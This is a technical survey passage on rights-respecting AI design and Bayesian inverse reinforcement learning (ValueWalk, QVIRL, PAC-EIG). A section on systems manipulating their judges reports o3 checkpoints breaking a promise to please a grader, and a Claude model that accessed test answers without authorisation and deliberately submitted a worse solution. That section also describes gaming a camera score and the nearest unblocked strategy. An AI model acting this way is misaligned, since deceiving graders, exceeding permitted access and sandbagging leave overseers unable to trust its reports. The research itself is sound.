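But the penalty doesn't help if the recogniser badly underestimates the risk. If it estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000 for a plan that has a 50% chance of violating a right, the expected penalty is 1 instead of 50,000. The estimates therefore have to be well calibrated, so that about 1 in 1,000 plans with an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 lead to a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky would like formal guarantees of this and mention Bayesian methods as one possibility, though it is doubtful whether these work for large systems. Testing alone is slow, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials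 without a violation.

### Three requirements for the whole system

A good recogniser is useless if the rest of the system can ignore it or get around it. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore require the system never to let other goals override rights, not to work against its own safeguard, and to act cautiously when uncertain.

Other goals could override rights if the reward had no upper limit, because a large enough reward would outweigh any finite penalty. Capping the reward prevents this, but it can change which risks the system takes. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible. The system converts the number into a capped reward, so that 100 descendants count as 90 and 1,000 count as 99. It then has to choose between a 50% chance of 100 descendants and a 25% chance of 1,000, with none otherwise:

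| Option | Expected descendants | Expected capped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 25% chance of 1,000 | 250 | 24.75 |

An owner who cares about the expected number would take the second option, but the system takes the first. It still ranks 1,000 descendants above 100, but the cap makes the extra 900 worth so little that they don't justify the risk. This distortion harms the owner, not the people whose rights the system must respect. It also matters little for jobs with a natural limit, such as cleaning a floor.

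Blocking every plan above the threshold would protect rights without a cap, because the size of the reward would make no difference. But a system trained only on its task would search for ways around the block. A robot blocked from locking the door might park its charging station across the doorway instead. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore want developers to train the system on the reward and the penalty together, so that avoiding violations is part of its goal.

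Joint training reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a search for the highest score favours plans whose risk the recogniser underestimates. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 harmful plans and its recogniser misses 12% of them, as the best judge in *UDHRBench* did. Then 120 harmful plans look safe, and the robot has to choose only one of them to do harm. A more capable robot can search through more plans, so its recogniser has to improve too.

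A cautious system should prefer solutions that people have already approved. If it has none and is unsure, it should ask a person or choose something clearly permissible, which may mean doing nothing. It could judge each plan by its worst plausible consequences and the strictest plausible reading of the law. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a self-driving car can't stop in the fast lane whenever it is unsure. And people who are asked constantly may start approving requests without reading them.

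### When a system manipulates its judges

A system trained to satisfy judges could do well by influencing them, for instance by misleading them about what it has done, just as a robot that measures cleanliness with a camera could get a perfect score by tampering with the picture. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this one of the main open challenges for their proposal, though they note that other approaches to AI safety face it too. It is especially awkward here because behaviour the judges approve complies by definition, even if the system manipulated them into approving it, at least until a later decision overturns the approval.

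Recent experiments suggest that training can push models in this direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models aim to please their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

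The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what the documents said the grader rewarded.

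Pleasing a grader differs from manipulating one, and these versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model would get. But Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a test, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a model aims to respect rights, since a model that aims to please the judges would behave the same way as long as the judges reward the right behaviour.

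As one remedy, Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest judging plans that the system never carries out. The system would write down each plan with a prediction of its consequences, and a random draw would decide whether to carry it out. People would check whether the predictions were accurate for the plans that go ahead. A later, better-equipped version of the adjudication system would judge the other plans from their descriptions. Because those plans were never carried out, their effects can't influence the verdict.

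However, the system still writes the description, and if it aims to please the judges, it has an incentive to make the plan sound harmless. It can't safely lie, because it can't predict which claims people will check, but it can leave things out. Other plans that went ahead may also have already influenced the judges. The random draw will also sometimes cancel a useful plan.

Bajgar and Horenovsky would also give the judges AI assistants to forecast consequences and uncover deception, but only for well-understood tasks. Such assistants could notice things that people miss, but they may all miss the same things. When Raina and colleagues had three AI models from different companies rate legal reasoning, the models agreed with each other more than the human raters did, but they agreed only weakly with the humans' average. Part of the gap is statistical, because the human ratings were nearly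 all high. Even so, agreement between several assistants would be poor evidence that they are right. The assistants also learn from graders, so they could learn to tell judges what the judges want to hear.

The remaining remedy is to let judges revise their decisions once they have better tools and can see the long-term consequences. A system that expects such revisions has less to gain from deceiving today's judges. The o3 results give the idea some support, since the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. They also show its weakness, because a system that expects never to be found out would not have this reason to be honest.

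The system must also give enough weight to later penalties when it plans. With a discount rate of 0.9, a penalty of 100,000 that arrives 100 steps later counts for less than 3 today. At 0.9999 it counts for about 99,000, so developers would need a rate very close to 1. But a system that gives so much weight to future verdicts has more reason to influence the judges, and Bajgar and Horenovsky leave open how to prevent this.

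## Learning what people want from their behaviour

A rights penalty limits how a robot pursues its goal, but somebody still has to supply the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids the need to write the goal down by inferring a reward from examples of good behaviour, or *demonstrations*. The robot can then search for a policy that earns this reward, even in situations nobody demonstrated. In their 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues list existing uses, including navigation in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic. Such systems generally infer a single reward, whereas Bajgar's methods track all the rewards consistent with the demonstrations.

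### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a grid of nine cells. A demonstrator walks to the top right corner, where the task ends. This behaviour fits two explanations. The corner might hold a large reward, or it might be mildly unpleasant and the demonstrator goes there to escape the other cells, which are also unpleasant.

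Further demonstrations remove some of this ambiguity, but not all of it. Suppose a reward gives 900 points for entering a room with no exit and takes away 100 for every step afterwards. With a discount rate of 0.9, the later losses add up to

100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 900

so entering the room is worth nothing overall. A person with this reward would behave exactly like a person who gains and loses nothing in the room.

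*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited demonstrations, under the model of behaviour that Bajgar uses. (Abate also co-authored Bajgar's main IRL papers.) Behaviour stays the same if reward moves between steps, as in the room example, or between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. Any other change to the reward would change behaviour. The changes that leave behaviour the same never affect how policies rank, as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same.

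A real robot sees only a few demonstrations, so many more rewards remain possible. Bayesian IRL starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards before any demonstration, and updates it to a *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the demonstrations. Unlike a single estimate, the posterior shows where the robot is uncertain. If closing a door is good under some likely rewards and bad under others, the robot can leave the door alone or ask.

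### A model of imperfect choices

To update the prior, the robot needs a model of how a person with a given reward would act. Bajgar's papers base it on the *Q-value* of an action, which is the total future reward expected from taking that action in a given state (the technical term for a situation) and acting optimally afterwards. The probability that the person takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ):

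P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum covers every available action a′, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action.

Suppose a woman carrying her shopping from the car to the house can walk around a flower bed or across it. She cares about the flowers, so walking around has a Q-value of 2 and walking across a Q-value of 1. She walks around 73% of the time if β = 1, and 98% of the time if β = 4.

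Suppose a robot initially assigns a 50% probability to her caring about the flowers and 50% to her preferring the shortcut, in which case the two Q-values are swapped. With β = 1, seeing her walk around once raises the probability that she cares about the flowers to 73%, and seeing three such walks raises it to 95%. With β = 4, a single walk raises it to 98%, so the robot's estimate depends heavily on the assumed β.

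### ValueWalk

Calculating the posterior exactly is usually impossible, so programs draw many sample rewards from it. PolicyWalk, a method from 2007, proposes a reward, works out the Q-values that follow from it, and uses them to check how well the reward explains the demonstrations before accepting or rejecting it. Working out the Q-values takes a lot of computation. The value of each action depends on the best actions afterwards, so the program has to solve the whole planning problem, and it may have to do so thousands of times.

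ValueWalk, the method that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes the Q-values and calculates the reward from them. For example, if an action has a Q-value of 9 and leads to a state where the best action is worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 its immediate reward must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. For all states and actions together, the calculation is

R = (I − γP̄)Q

Here Q and R list the Q-value and the reward of every action in every state, and I is the identity matrix. P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from each state and action to each next state and the best action there. This takes no planning, because the proposed Q-values determine the best action.

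The reversal also makes it easy to calculate how a small change in the Q-values would affect the posterior probability. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique that jumps to distant but still plausible answers instead of taking small random steps. To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk this technique. They measured the seconds needed per *effective sample*, a count that corrects for samples that closely resemble earlier ones:

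| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. The sampling technique increased the speed about 13 times, and starting from Q-values increased it a further 24 times. On the nine-cell grid, the posteriors of ValueWalk and PolicyWalk matched.

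That grid also contained an obstacle with a reward of −30, which the demonstrator always avoided. ValueWalk assigned almost all the probability to rewards that made the obstacle worse than the two cells below it. It could do this because it had a full description of how moves work, including those on the route the demonstrator didn't take. AVRIL, a faster method from 2021 that lacks this description, rated the obstacle no lower than most other cells. ValueWalk would have the same weakness without the description.

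Bajgar and colleagues then tested ValueWalk on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. With 15 demonstrations, both ValueWalk and AVRIL came close to the expert's performance, but ValueWalk needed fewer to get there. AVRIL was also badly overconfident at first. In the landing task, it gave the expert's actions a typical probability of about 1 in 20,000, even though only four actions were possible. However, AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes to train, while ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours.

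### A faster approximation

The 2026 method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), needs less computation because it doesn't draw samples. It trains a neural network to produce a bell-shaped distribution over Q-values, then derives the rewards from that. On 100 random 64-cell grids, Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL. QVIRL also learned to play two video games from screen pixels, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that keeps only one estimate, scored 20.0 and 740.

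QVIRL's intervals were accurate on grids whose rewards came from the same distribution it used as its prior, and it also had the correct β. An exact Bayesian method is guaranteed to be calibrated under those conditions, so the result shows that QVIRL's approximation is good. It does not show that the intervals would be accurate for people, whose rewards and habits nobody knows in advance.

Using the posterior also did little to make the policy more cautious in this test. Bajgar and colleagues trained a second policy to do well in the worst 10% of cases under QVIRL's posterior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy 100, the second policy's actual performance was 66.9, compared with 70.8 for the first. In the worst cases, measured with ValueWalk's more exact posterior, the second policy scored 49.7 and the first 49.0.

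### Choosing what to demonstrate

Demonstrations take up people's time, and the situations where a robot most needs to be reliable may be rare in everyday life. In *active* IRL, the machine chooses the state from which a person starts the next demonstration. For instance, it could start a simulated drive just before a dangerous junction.

A natural choice is the state with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the average amount the demonstration would reduce the machine's uncertainty. In the flower bed example, the robot starts with two equally likely explanations, so it has one bit of uncertainty. Watching the woman once removes 0.87 bits on average if β = 4, but only 0.16 bits if β = 1, because her behaviour is then a less reliable guide to what she wants. Watching her on an empty path doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

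Bajgar, Gould and colleagues developed the first version of this approach for a 2024 workshop, in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They compared it with an earlier method that requests demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. Their test grid included a "jail", a cell that nobody can leave. Every action there has the same result, so the demonstrator chooses at random, which makes the actions as hard to predict as possible. The earlier method therefore requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing.

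Bajgar and colleagues designed the jail to expose this flaw, but the flaw also appears in ordinary grids. In their 2025 experiments on random grids, the earlier method made little progress after about 50 queries because it kept returning to cells where several actions were about equally good.

The workshop paper also found that the machine learned more from a whole route than from a single action. It learned even more from as many actions as the route contained, each taken in a separately chosen state. Which method is better depends on how much of the person's time each takes. A driver would probably find it easier to drive for a minute than to label hundreds of unrelated moments.

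### PAC-EIG and its guarantee

The 2025 paper offers two ways to choose the next demonstration. Reward-EIG targets information about the reward itself. PAC-EIG targets only the information needed to act well, so it ignores the exact reward of a cell once it is clear that the robot should avoid it.

PAC stands for *probably approximately correct*. *Regret* is the expected reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. A policy is probably approximately correct if, according to the posterior, its regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 0.1, there must be at least a 90% chance that the policy's regret is at most 0.1.

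Bajgar and colleagues use an example to show that seeking information about total regret would not work. A robot can take a safe action worth 0, or choose between two others worth +50 and −100 without knowing which is which. It takes the safe action, so its regret is certainly 50. A demonstration would reveal the better action, but it would add no information about the size of the regret. PAC-EIG therefore compares the robot's chosen action with each alternative separately. It classifies the chosen action as at least as good, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because small losses accumulate. With γ = 0.9, losing 0.01 at every step adds up to 0.1.

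The proof that PAC-EIG eventually succeeds has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the criterion yet, there is some state where the robot's chosen action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being worse than the best one by ε(1 − γ) or more, where |S| is the number of states.
2. The robot always chooses the action most likely to be optimal, so that action also has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being optimal, where |A| is the number of actions. A person would behave differently in the two cases, so a demonstration in that state provides at least a certain minimum of information on average.
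3. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain this minimum only a limited number of times before some policy meets the criterion.

Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain gives an upper limit on the expected number of queries:

4 h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

Here h is the largest possible initial uncertainty, log(3) |S| |A| (|A| − 1). The largest grid in the experiments had 100 states and 5 actions, with β = 4 and γ = 0.9. For that grid, with ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 9.1 trillion queries, which would take around 290,000 years at one per second. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the limit is tight. It is useful in practice because it rules out the method getting stuck forever, as the earlier one did in the jail.

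### Results on the grids

Bajgar and colleagues ran each experiment on 16 random versions of a grid. In the jail grid, both PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG led to an optimal policy within 10 queries every time.

On the 100-cell grid, each task started in one of only two cells, so large parts of the grid hardly mattered. A variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to the states the robot expects to visit reached zero regret and met the criterion by query 50. The unweighted version, the only one the theorem covers, did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, a method from 2018, so the advantage on this grid came from the weighting.

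ActiveVaR requests a demonstration in the state where the robot could plausibly lose the most, which can be less useful than a demonstration elsewhere. Suppose a robot faces two choices in a row and doesn't know the right answer to either. The first gains or loses 2 points, and the second 10. ActiveVaR requests a demonstration of the first choice, because both possible losses still lie ahead. With γ = 0.9 and tasks equally likely to start at either choice, that demonstration reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while a demonstration of the second choice would reduce it to 1. Even so, ActiveVaR roughly matched both new methods on the 64-cell grid, where tasks could start anywhere.

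In the 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues extended active learning to the spacecraft landing task. They combined QVIRL with Reward-EIG and with ActiveVaR, and both combinations did much better than choosing starting states at random. They did not test PAC-EIG on this task, and its proof requires a finite number of states and actions.

### When the model of the person is wrong

In the PAC-EIG and QVIRL experiments, the demonstrators were programs that followed the exp(βQ) formula, and the learner knew their β. A person's β is unknown, but an error in it can be fairly harmless because only the product βQ appears in the formula. If the true β is 4 and the learner assumes 2, it infers Q-values twice as large as the true ones and still ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, no error in β changes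 the ranking.

The scale still matters if the robot has to weigh the learned reward against something else. Doubling the reward halves the relative weight of a fixed rights penalty. Assuming too large a β shrinks the reward, so a regret of 0.2 could look like 0.1 and a policy could seem to meet the PAC criterion when it doesn't. Assuming too small a β would inflate the reward and weaken a rights penalty, unless the prior keeps the learned rewards from growing. In QVIRL's tests with a wrong β, though, a slight underestimate did less harm to the learned policy than an overestimate.

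Skalse and Abate show that a wrong β is the only error that leaves the robot's full ranking of policies intact. With other errors, the robot can still find the best policy if the person's most likely action is always the best one, so occasional slips don't prevent this. Regular mistakes do mislead the robot. If a driver usually takes a slower road out of habit, the robot will infer that the driver likes the slower road.

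The robot also has to know how the person discounts the future and how actions lead to outcomes. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the robot's assumptions about the discount rate or the effects of actions are even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can be 0.5 or more, which makes them almost unrelated. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three standard models of behaviour is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable when the robot sees only a few demonstrations.

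The room with no exit shows how this can happen. Its gains and losses cancel at a discount rate of 0.9, but entering it means a net loss of 111 points at 0.91 and almost a million at 0.9999, a rate that would make a robot give significant weight to distant rights penalties. A reward learned from people who discount at 0.9 could therefore mislead a robot that plans with a rate close to 1, even if the robot's model of those people was perfect.

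These are worst cases. A prior that treats a reward of 900 as practically impossible would exclude the room, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards as one remedy. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward, which is hard to check when that reward is unknown. PAC-EIG also assumes complete knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes, which the designer of a grid has but the maker of a household robot does not.

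### The link to rights

In their 2023 paper, Bajgar and Horenovsky name IRL as one of several ways for a machine to learn about rights, and they call for well-calibrated estimates of risk. Bayesian IRL could contribute to both, because it learns from behaviour and tracks its uncertainty. But neither the ValueWalk paper nor the PAC-EIG paper describes training a system to recognise rights violations. The PAC-EIG paper is motivated by Stuart Russell's principles for beneficial AI. Under these principles, a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, which it doesn't know at first and has to learn from behaviour.

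Learning people's preferences is different from learning their rights. If a man always cuts across his neighbour's flower bed, a robot could use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer correctly that he values the shortcut. But if the robot took the same shortcut, a court might find that it had violated the neighbour's property rights. IRL is therefore better suited to setting the robot's goal than to deciding which plans it must discard.

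The PAC criterion is also looser than a rights safeguard would need to be. With δ = 0.1, it allows a 10% chance that the regret exceeds ε, and it doesn't restrict how large the regret could then be. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 would raise the theorem's limit on the number of queries a hundredfold, to more than 900 trillion.
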